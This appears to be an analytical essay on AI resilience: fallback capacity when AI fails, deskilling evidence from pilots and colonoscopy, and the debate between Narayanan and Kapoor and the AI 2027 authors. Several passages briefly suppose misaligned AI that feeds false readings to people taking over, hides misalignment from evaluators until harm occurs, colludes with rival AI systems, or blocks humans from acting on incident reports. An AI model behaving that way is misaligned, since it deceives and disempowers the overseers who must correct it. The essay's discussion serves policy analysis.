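Delays are a nuisance when nothing is wrong, so they are best used selectively. Since October 2024, British banks have been allowed to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, while ordinary payments go through at once. A company could let an agent answer routine questions immediately but hold any message that contains customer records. This works only if the company can recognise the risky messages. Delays are also useless for many physical actions.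 A self-driving car, for example, can't wait for approval before it brakes.

Releasing a model's weights is the extreme case of a step that is hard to undo. Casper and Mindermann warn that once a developer releases them, the risks spread "internationally and irreversibly". A system like Control Room can block requests on OpenAI's own servers, but it has no effect on a copy that someone else has downloaded or stolen. A developer that plans to release a model's weights can first offer the model on its own servers for some months, and withdraw it if a serious fault appears.

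## Can organisations still work without AI when it fails?

When an organisation halts an AI system to stop its mistakes, it also loses the work the system was doing. If a hospital switches off a faulty system that schedules its operating theatres, somebody still has to schedule tomorrow's operations. *Fallback capacity* is the people, skills, equipment and procedures that let an organisation keep working when it withdraws an automated system. Without it, managers may leave a faulty system running because the alternative is no service at all.

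Each part of fallback capacity can decay while the automated system is working well:

- Skills fade, or never form, when people stop doing the task themselves.
- Staff numbers fall as experienced people retire and employers don't replace them.
- Equipment such as hand switches, radios and paper forms breaks or disappears.
- Records become useless to people if only the software can read them.
- Practice lapses, so nobody knows who should take over or how.

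An organisation needs all of these parts at once. For example, ten skilled schedulers can do little if the patient list exists only in the failed system.

### How quickly must people take over?

Falling back on people prevents serious harm only if

time needed to start manual working < time the service can be down.

Losing a skill can be disastrous when people must take over from a failed AI immediately, but only inconvenient when the work can wait. A pilot may have to take over a landing within seconds, whereas a clinic can usually postpone routine examinations for a week.

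People must also work fast enough once they have started. Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims a day, and its staff can handle 300 by hand. After ten working days without AI, 7,000 claims are waiting. If the restored system can process 1,200 a day, it reduces the backlog by only 200 a day, because new claims keep arriving, and needs another 35 working days to clear it. An office that can't match the AI's speed should at least decide in advance which claims to handle first.

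The AI may also fail when the work is hardest. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI systems in critical infrastructure struggle with cascading failures and crises that go beyond their training assumptions. People who have worked without the AI only in quiet periods would then have to take over during a crisis.

### The Ukrainian power grid

On 23 December 2015, attackers took remote control of the computers that three Ukrainian electricity companies used to run their local networks. CyOTE (2025), an industrial-security programme at Idaho National Laboratory, reports that the attackers opened breakers (large switches) at more than 50 substations and cut off about 225,000 customers. According to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, they also tried to obstruct the repair by wiping computers, ruining communication devices at substations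 and scheduling backup power supplies to disconnect.

Field crews went to the substations, switched them to manual operation and closed the breakers by hand. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, reports that power was back everywhere within three to six hours.

These companies were fairly automated. E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) observes that their ability to open many breakers remotely made them attractive targets. But the breakers could also be operated by hand, and the companies still employed people who knew how to do it. SANS warned that utilities more dependent on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems manually.

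About two months after the outage, CISA reported that all three companies were still running under constrained operations. The outage was also small by national standards, and crews can reach 50 substations in an evening but not 5,000. E-ISAC and SANS recommend keeping spare devices, arranging help from other utilities, and learning to run a damaged network as separate islands. CISA adds that contingency plans should assume the control system is actively working against safe operation. The same advice suits a utility run by AI agents, since a misbehaving agent might give false readings to the people trying to replace it.

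### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have used automation for decades. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator at different levels of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls reasonably well, although only two said they practised at least sometimes with all the automatic aids off.

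The pilots had much more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Without the flight computer, only one pilot completed an arrival, an approach and an aborted landing without a significant navigation error. The researchers also disabled the fault warnings and made every airspeed reading wrong. All but one pilot followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, and half set it off four or more times.

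Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots, so the study can't show how much skill each had lost. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors. This fits, but doesn't prove, the idea that people keep these skills by following what the automation is doing. *Flying the Needles* (2016) is less reassuring about hand skills. It tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual approach and concluded that automation erodes fine-motor flying skills as well.

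The weakness in diagnosing faults is especially worrying because people need that skill to know when to take over. Training may not preserve the skill. Seven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised recognising puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures.

### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

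The best-known medical evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI to highlight suspicious growths in late 2021, on some days but not others. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before AI arrived with 648 that the same 19 experienced doctors carried out without AI in the three months after. The share of examinations that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

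Lost skill is only one possible explanation, because the researchers did not assign patients at random to the two periods. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Their caseload nearly doubled, and the different patients or heavier workload could have lowered the rate. The two centres with the highest starting rates also had the largest falls, and an unusually high rate tends to drop back by chance. But the later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, and that might have been expected to raise the rate.

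With AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had managed earlier without it. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, but it may be a sign that something besides unaided skill had changed. The doctors were also still doing almost half of their examinations without AI, so they had had little chance to lose the skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and focused when the AI was off. If so, occasional days without AI may not be enough to preserve performance.

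A later trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal, a difference well within chance. But the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial can't rule out a substantial loss.

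Both studies could be right. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors during a period when they were using AI on other days, whereas Pedersen and colleagues tested them after AI had gone. A loss caused by inattention might disappear once doctors know they will no longer have AI to help. If so, their performance might recover during a long outage but still suffer on the first day.

Other results are mildly encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady, and an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. But doctors may naturally improve over three years, which could hide some loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, by Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), found that trainees taught with AI did better in later examinations,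 but the study included only six doctors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill in just one study, the Polish one. Lasting loss of skill among doctors is therefore plausible but unproven.

### Losing a skill and never learning it

Most research on chatbots is about people who are still learning. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes randomised experiments in which 1,222 people worked on arithmetic or reading problems, some with AI and some without. After only 10 to 15 minutes, those who lost access to AI did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it.

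How people use AI seems to affect how well they perform without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several studies with conflicting results. In one by Barcaui, students with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. In another, by Contractor and Reyes, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were concentrated among people who asked the assistant to explain ideas, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

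In the longest and largest study, Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months (a working paper summarised in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, 2026). After the students adopted AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. This was not a randomised experiment, and *Epistemic Transfer* cautions that the short experiments don't establish durable skill loss either.

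An organisation's ability to work without AI suffers more when staff never learn a skill than when they get rusty. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, says that restoring the practice AI displaced is in principle a straightforward remedy for a lost skill. An expert who is out of practice may need a few weeks of this, but someone who never learned the job needs the whole training.

Employers could easily miss either problem. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had used AI on logic puzzles solved 3.42 a minute once it was unavailable, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked for it. The gap may simply be because weaker players asked for help. But people who used AI scored higher with it than they then did alone, so a manager who looks only at everyday output will probably overestimate how well staff would cope in an outage.

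### When the experts have retired

Skills help only if enough people have them. *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (Price, 2026) cites COBOL, an old programming language that many US government systems still use, as a warning. Introductory courses rarely teach it, so fewer and fewer people know it. When the pandemic put millions out of work in 2020, states had to call COBOL programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment benefits running.

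Price worries that AI could cause similar shortages before it can replace the workers. Students may avoid jobs that require long training if they expect machines to take them, and employers may stop offering the training. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but hospitals still needed radiologists a decade later.

An organisation may have to start training replacements years before it runs short of people who can work without AI. Suppose a utility has 100 operators who can run its network by hand, 10% of those remaining leave each year, and it hires no replacements. If it needs 40 to keep essential services going, it falls below that number in the ninth year. If a new operator takes five years to train, the utility must start training in the fourth year, when it still has 66 operators and no obvious problem.

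### Can utilities still reverse course?

Pendleton and colleagues apply this worry to infrastructure as a whole in *Load-Bearing*, published on 3 December by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They find that AI is becoming essential to managing the US energy grid, transport safety and communications networks. They expect it to gradually displace human labour, making these services more dependent on AI and leaving people fewer chances to intervene or turn back. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Those utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since.

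AI in turn depends on electricity, water and telecommunications. If a grid operator relied on AI in a distant data centre to restart the grid, a blackout could cut its connection to that AI. The operator therefore needs restart instructions that work without the AI.

Pendleton and colleagues base their recommendations on established practice in adding digital technology to critical systems, and address them to businesses and every level of government. They want organisations to act now, before changes in AI models and their place in infrastructure make it "prohibitively costly to reverse course or fix problems". This forecast is most convincing for changes that remove the staff and equipment needed to work without AI. A utility that has dismissed its operators and removed its hand switches would need years to reverse course, while one that uses AI to predict demand can return to its old method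 in a week if it kept the software.

*The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report from the OT Cyber Coalition, similarly argues that keeping services running should become a central aim of US AI security policy. It was published in November after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. The coalition's members have an interest in government spending on security, but the events in Ukraine support the basic point.

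### What it costs to keep people able to take over

Organisations can preserve fallback capacity in several ways, all of which cost something even if the AI never fails.

| Measure | What the organisation does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drills | Runs the service without AI from time to time | Slower or poorer service during the drill |
| Staged dependence | Gives AI more work only after staff pass a drill at the current level | Savings arrive later |
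| Several suppliers | Keeps a second system ready | Two contracts, two installations and more training |
| Minimum staffing | Keeps enough trained people to run essential services | Wages for work that AI could do |
| Exit plans | Keeps records in a form people can read and tests moving them elsewhere | Legal work, storage and regular trials |

A drill can do harm if the AI is better than the people. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, a clinic that switched off its AI for 200 patients would find adenomas in about 16 fewer of them. Pedersen and colleagues saw no benefit from AI among experienced doctors, so drills with them could do much less harm. Simulators avoid the problem, and Casner and colleagues think simulator practice could maintain pilots' navigation and diagnostic skills.

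Drills also have to exercise the skills staff need when the AI fails. Under the aviation rules that Casner and colleagues describe, pilots can't fly on instruments alone after six months of inactivity. But a busy airline pilot easily meets that rule while the automation does most of the flying. A rule for AI should count the hours staff work without it and require drills with surprise faults that they have to diagnose.

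A second supplier adds little protection if both products run on the same underlying model or in the same data centre. Even with two independent systems, an organisation may want some people who can work without either. Maersk, for example, got through its ten days of rebuilding mostly because its employees could run the business by hand.

The limits in staged dependence can vary by sector and task. Sharma and Pursiainen propose four kinds of human oversight and match them to sectors by task complexity, level of risk and how severe a failure would be. A water company could let AI schedule maintenance on its own but require an operator to approve changes to chemical dosing.

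Competition discourages all these measures because firms must pay for them every year but may not benefit for decades. Suppose a firm makes a profit of $2 million a year, and keeping a reserve of trained staff would cost $600,000 a year. Without the reserve, an outage that happens once in 20 years would cost the firm $8 million and its customers another $20 million. On average, the reserve would save the firm $400,000 a year, which is less than it costs. But it would save the firm and its customers $1.4 million a year in total. A firm that pays for the reserve gives up 30% of its profit and may lose business to a cheaper rival. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* describes competitive pressure already disrupting the usual sequence of planning, testing and gradual integration.

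Regulators can remove this disadvantage by requiring every competitor to keep a minimum staff and pass the same drill. Alternatively, the public can pay. Price proposes building a reserve of critical workers, like a military reserve, through programmes that train people, preserve knowledge and maintain skills. Reservists would still need regular practice on current equipment and employers willing to release them in an emergency.

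### Old skills that people can safely lose

People have let many skills lapse without disaster. Few drivers can harness a horse, and few engineers can use a slide rule. Keeping every old skill alive would take effort better spent elsewhere, and few people would want a hospital to maintain a worse method for its own sake.

Letting a skill go is safe when the tool that replaces it rarely fails everywhere at once. If an engineer's calculator breaks, a colleague's still works. It is also safe when the service can be delayed. Even if the Polish doctors did lose some skill, a clinic whose AI failed could postpone most routine colonoscopies until the AI was working again.

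Letting a skill lapse may also be harmless if people can relearn it before they need it. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, then brought it back in 2015 amid concern that an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation. Sextants, almanacs and people who knew the method still existed, and the Navy had time to teach it. The states that needed COBOL programmers in 2020 had no time to train new ones, and were lucky that enough experienced programmers were still alive and willing to work.

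AI differs from the calculator because systems from a few suppliers may replace many skills in many organisations over the same period. A town whose water engineers have all retired may then be unable to borrow any from neighbouring towns, because theirs have retired too.

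## How do advocates of resilience answer the objection, and what do they concede?

Critics of resilience object that it fails whenever people can't notice a harm in time, survive it or repair it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that resilience includes defences that work before any harm occurs, and that restrictions on AI also depend on detection. They also argue that the worst scenario is too speculative to justify restrictions, and that most resilience measures are useful however AI develops. They have also conceded a good deal, both to the journalist Derek Thompson and in a joint essay with their best-known opponents.

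### The exchange with Derek Thompson

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, praised *AI as Normal Technology* as one of the wisest things he had read about AI. He agreed that it fitted much of the evidence, since US unemployment was still under 5% three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. Then he asked what would happen if it was wrong. He cited an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a 60% chance that AI will reach *recursive self-improvement* by 2028, in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI in turn.

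Kapoor and Narayanan replied in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They read Thompson as supporting "extraordinary" government action, such as stopping companies from selling products that officials consider too dangerous. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it restricts people because of harms that haven't happened, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They accept that precaution is sometimes justified but want stronger reasons for it.

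Kapoor and Narayanan also warn that restrictions tend to grow. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a US Senate bill would have made it a crime to publish bomb-making instructions online. The government also limited exports of encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking and shopping. They therefore ask supporters of AI restrictions to say where they would stop, such as whether they would ban open-weight models or limit where AI researchers can travel.

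That is a fair question, but their test also counts against some of the measures they favour. A law requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders is a precaution that burdens honest suppliers and customers to stop a rare attacker. Its defenders would say that the burden is small and the danger is large, but someone could defend a three-month delay for one unusually dangerous model on the same grounds. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, since they regard voluntary testing before release as a mild intervention that could help defenders prepare.

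### Defences that work before harm

Narayanan and Kapoor's broad definition of resilience includes preventing harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes a similar view, dividing resilience into resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting afterwards. A hospital, for example, can resist a cyberattack by requiring a second proof of identity at login, absorb it by isolating infected machines, recover by restoring files from offline backups, and adapt by reporting what happened so that others can prepare.

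However, people can build a specific barrier only against a danger they have foreseen, and Casper and Mindermann point out that preparing for unknown incidents is difficult. Barriers are also rarely perfect. If a barrier stops 99% of attempts and criminals make 100 independent attempts, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. A bank can absorb one successful fraud and improve its checks, but if the one success starts a pandemic, society has to rely on the other stages of resilience.

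A definition this broad also makes it harder to say what resilience excludes. Woollaston (2026) consulted more than 50 experts for *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, and they couldn't entirely agree on a definition. A backup team uses the term to mean restoring a system after an AI agent deletes something, while a governance team uses it to mean having proof for regulators. If checking who buys dangerous DNA counts as resilience, while checking who uses a dangerous model counts as nonproliferation, the two policies differ mainly in where they put the barrier. Governments can then compare how easily attackers get around each barrier and how much it burdens honest users.

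### Restrictions also need detection

A government can't enforce a limit on AI without finding out who is breaking it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that criminals will ignore licensing rules, and that monitoring data centres will become less practical as training gets cheaper. They see no bottleneck for AI equivalent to enriched uranium, which nuclear weapons need and which is hard to obtain. That bottleneck has made nuclear nonproliferation somewhat enforceable, though it has still taken decades of diplomacy and inspections, and sometimes military confrontation.

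They also expect restrictions to fail abruptly, through a leak or a breakthrough that makes training much cheaper. Kapoor and Narayanan write, "The damage will be that much greater when the dam eventually breaks."

The AI Futures Project finds it surprising that governments would be better able to respond when more actors have powerful AI. It asks whether a government that wanted to tighten sanctions on terrorist groups after an attack would find this easier with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. It adds that most real proposals target large companies or involve treaties between countries, and that many exempt open-source projects.

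Control is easier while only a few companies have the technology, as the banking example suggests, but this advantage disappears once the technology leaks. Some breaches are much easier to detect than others. Inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding a data centre that uses as much electricity as a town, but very little chance with a stolen file on a private computer.

The argument about the dam is strongest against a government that relies on restrictions alone. Suppose a restriction keeps a model that is good at hacking away from criminals for six months. If hospitals fix 10% of their remaining security flaws each month, they will have fixed 47% by the time criminals get the model. If they fix only 1% a month, they will have fixed 6%. Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions can gain only a few months, so they want governments to invest in resilience urgently. But the better governments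 follow that advice, the more useful those months become, because more flaws are fixed in that time.

### Is catastrophic misalignment too speculative?

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They call a risk *speculative* if its true level might be zero and further research or observation could settle the matter. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but only because they hadn't yet measured its path precisely. Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider nuclear war speculative in this sense, because more observations are unlikely to show whether it will happen.

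Narayanan and Kapoor also object to multiplying the probability of an AI catastrophe by the damage it would do. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier accidents, but there are no comparable records for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They add that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They still want governments to fund research that reduces the uncertainty, and to rely on resilience in the meantime.

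The AI Futures Project replies that the distinction is incoherent. Forecasts of nuclear war vary widely too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to act on harms such as the erosion of social trust, though nobody has a precise model of those either.

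The AI Futures Project compares their position with early reactions to COVID-19. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought. "Growthers" extrapolated from the rapid spread of the virus, while "base-raters" doubted that such trends would last. The growthers were right. The group considers the objection that it has picked a scare that came true and ignored others, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. It replies that it only wants people to use their best judgement under uncertainty and not to treat great uncertainty as evidence of safety.

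The AI Futures Project is right that the difference is one of degree. The asteroid is an awkward example for Narayanan and Kapoor because governments took a speculative risk seriously at very little cost. The International Asteroid Warning Network had agreed in advance to issue a warning whenever an object more than ten metres across had over a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. It issued one for YR4 in January 2025, and space agencies discussed how they might respond. By the end of February, new measurements had reduced the estimated chance almost to zero.

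Waiting for better measurements was also safe, because astronomers could expect them years before 2032. When Arrow and Fisher argue for waiting, they likewise assume that the forest survey will arrive before the decision. Nobody can guarantee such early evidence of misalignment, because a deceptive system might hide it until the damage was done. A speculative risk is a good reason to wait only if researchers can expect to detect the problem before it does harm.

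The argument about freedom is stronger, but it rules out less than it seems to. Contested evidence can justify a restriction that starts modestly and is reviewed regularly much more easily than a permanent ban. The Montreal Protocol took this approach when it restricted CFCs before the science was settled.

### Measures that help whatever AI becomes

Narayanan and Kapoor describe three of their four groups of measures as "no regret" policies, which should help even if their view of AI is wrong. Their opponents mostly agree. The AI Futures Project supports transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and considers Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents".

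A measure that helps in every future can still fall short in some of them. Incident reports would be useful if AI became far more capable than people, but they wouldn't stop a system that could prevent anyone from acting on them. "No regret" measures also cost money that could be spent on other defences.

At least one of these measures could also do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor want to encourage defenders, such as software developers, to adopt AI. The AI Futures Project answers that there is no defence if both the attacker's AI and the defender's are misaligned. In its scenario, American and Chinese systems that are supposed to guard against each other make a deal instead.

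A utility that uses AI to protect its network has to give the AI some access to the network, which is itself a risk. An AI that reports flaws for engineers to repair is much less dangerous than one that can reconfigure the network, so this defence is safest when people make the changes themselves. Tools that find flaws for defenders can also help attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

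### The concessions

In November 2025 Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with three people who co-wrote *AI 2027*. It discusses "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best people, at virtually everything. The table combines the essay's main concessions with those in Narayanan and Kapoor's other essays.

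| What Narayanan and Kapoor concede | Where | Consequence for resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Open models and competition might make a superintelligent AI harder to control | Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025 | These measures are a bet on what AI will become |
| Very rapid adoption could leave regulators too late | Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025 | There may be little time to correct mistakes |
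| Attackers can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI | Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026 | Slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse |
| Some restrictions can give defenders time | Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026 | Restrictions and resilience can work together |
| Governments have done too little to build resilience | Both essays | Some of the necessary defences don't exist yet |
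| AI will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that evaluations miss | Asterisk, 2025 | Passing tests isn't enough to earn trust |
| AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems | Asterisk, 2025 | Some limits must come before any harm |
| Strong AGI within a decade would not be normal | Asterisk, 2025 | The argument from slow change would no longer apply |

Narayanan and Kapoor qualify the point about rapid adoption, saying in April 2025 that they had seen no examples of it in consequential tasks, even where there was no regulation. The AI Futures Project thinks they were looking in the wrong place, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospital having decided to adopt it. The study shows that a technology can reach important work through individuals, where regulators are less likely to notice. It doesn't show that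 AI controls much medical care, because asking a chatbot for a second opinion is very different from letting it choose the treatment.

The joint essay takes the concession about evaluations further than calling deception an engineering problem. It recommends treating every AI system as possibly misaligned and never giving one enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. This would bound the harm even when testers miss the misalignment. The two sides still disagree about how long such limits would hold. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other controls to help manage the effects of AI, while the *AI 2027* authors expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

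Zaremba, another advocate of resilience, uses *Resilience in the age of AI* to set out the programme of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he compares AI with electricity, which became safe through insulated wires, circuit breakers and building codes. But he concedes that speed is the one critical difference. Society took decades to make electricity safe and, he writes, will have only years to do the same for AI.

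### Would AI discover new science by 2029?

The joint essay also forecast that the world in early 2029 would look much as it did in 2025, with AI still unable to discover new science independently. The *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely".

This was tested in mathematics within about a year. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

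The forecast can now be defended only by relying on the word "independently". Mowshowitz reports in another post, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that Alpöge guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". But the forecast was supposed to hold until 2029, and for mathematics it already looks wrong or very nearly so. In August, before the Riemann proof, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* argued that AI models were nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. That argument is much harder to accept now.

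AI has done less well at other kinds of research. Kapoor and colleagues gave agents open-ended AI research to do, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers the agents produced. A computer can check a proof, but someone has to judge whether an AI experiment was worth doing and what it showed. Medicine and the social sciences also need experiments on people, which take time however clever the researcher is. So the forecast may still hold for much of science.

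A capability can be dangerous even if it is confined to mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased models, which no organisation had yet adopted. Slow adoption in hospitals and offices would not have delayed these findings.

### Does the promise to change course have a trigger?

Narayanan and Kapoor's advice on open releases and competition includes being ready to change course if AI's trajectory changes, but they don't say how large a change would justify doing so. In their first essay, they name the adoption rate of new AI applications as a key metric, but set no level at which governments should act. In the joint essay, both sides said they were working on metrics that would show which side's predicted future was arriving. A footnote quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier admission that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive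 self-improvement.

In November 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organisation called STABL, which will measure progress toward recursive self-improvement. They plan to repeat their tests of AI research regularly to get early warning of AI's effects. As with the dashboard on young workers' jobs, nobody has agreed what level would require governments to act.

The lack of a trigger already matters. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen in one year by as much as they would previously have risen in two, and that AI assistance accounted for 80% of the acceleration. The estimate is very uncertain. Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful.

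Nobody chose a threshold beforehand for deciding whether AI's trajectory had changed, so each side can fit METR's result to its own view, much as people explained away the early warning about Vioxx. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion could say that it has begun. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted a gradual increase in the automation of AI development, and could say that this is what METR found.

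A trigger could use STABL's tests. For example, if reviewers accepted agents' papers in two successive rounds without knowing who wrote them, governments could suspend open releases of the most capable models until an independent panel had reported. A false alarm would deprive researchers and defenders of access for some months. The threshold would need regular review, since AI might become dangerous without being able to write a good paper.

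The trigger would have to work early because nobody can recall an open model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up even if each looks acceptable. If each release raised the risk by 5% over the one before, 15 releases would double it. Officials who compared each model only with its predecessor might never object. The promise to change course is therefore hardest to keep for open releases, even though they are one of the main measures the promise is supposed to make safe.

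### How much resilience exists?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, calls current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested". Some are fairly mature, such as plans for responding to cyberattacks, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage. There is little concrete evidence of how well most measures work against harms from AI.

Testing each measure separately wouldn't be enough, because one defence can depend on another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because airline staff couldn't get to work by road or rail. A hospital with excellent backups could have a similar problem if its electricity supplier had none.

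The report also finds a funding gap. Resilience benefits everyone a little, so each company has a reason to let others pay for it. The UK AI Security Institute's grants for protecting society totaled at most £4 million, while OpenAI's Stargate project alone involved pledges of $500 billion for computing infrastructure over four years.

Funders have announced much larger sums since then:

- Around June, the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. Its pledge of $25 billion for the years ahead also covers life sciences and curing disease, and Zaremba doesn't say how much will go to resilience.
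- In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its security models, training, technical support and partnerships for people who protect essential services.
- In October, the British government put £100 million into an AI biosecurity laboratory. According to Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, the two companies will add up to £200 million in credits and model access, but no cash.

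These commitments are serious but small compared with spending on AI itself. The Foundation's $130 million is about a thousandth of one year's share of the Stargate pledge. It is also less than the recent cut of about $205 million a year in US spending on genomic surveillance.

Much of the new support is access to the donors' own products. This can help a small hospital that can't afford a security team, but it can't pay for air filters or nurses. It may also leave many defenders exposed to the same faults, because they rely on the same few models.
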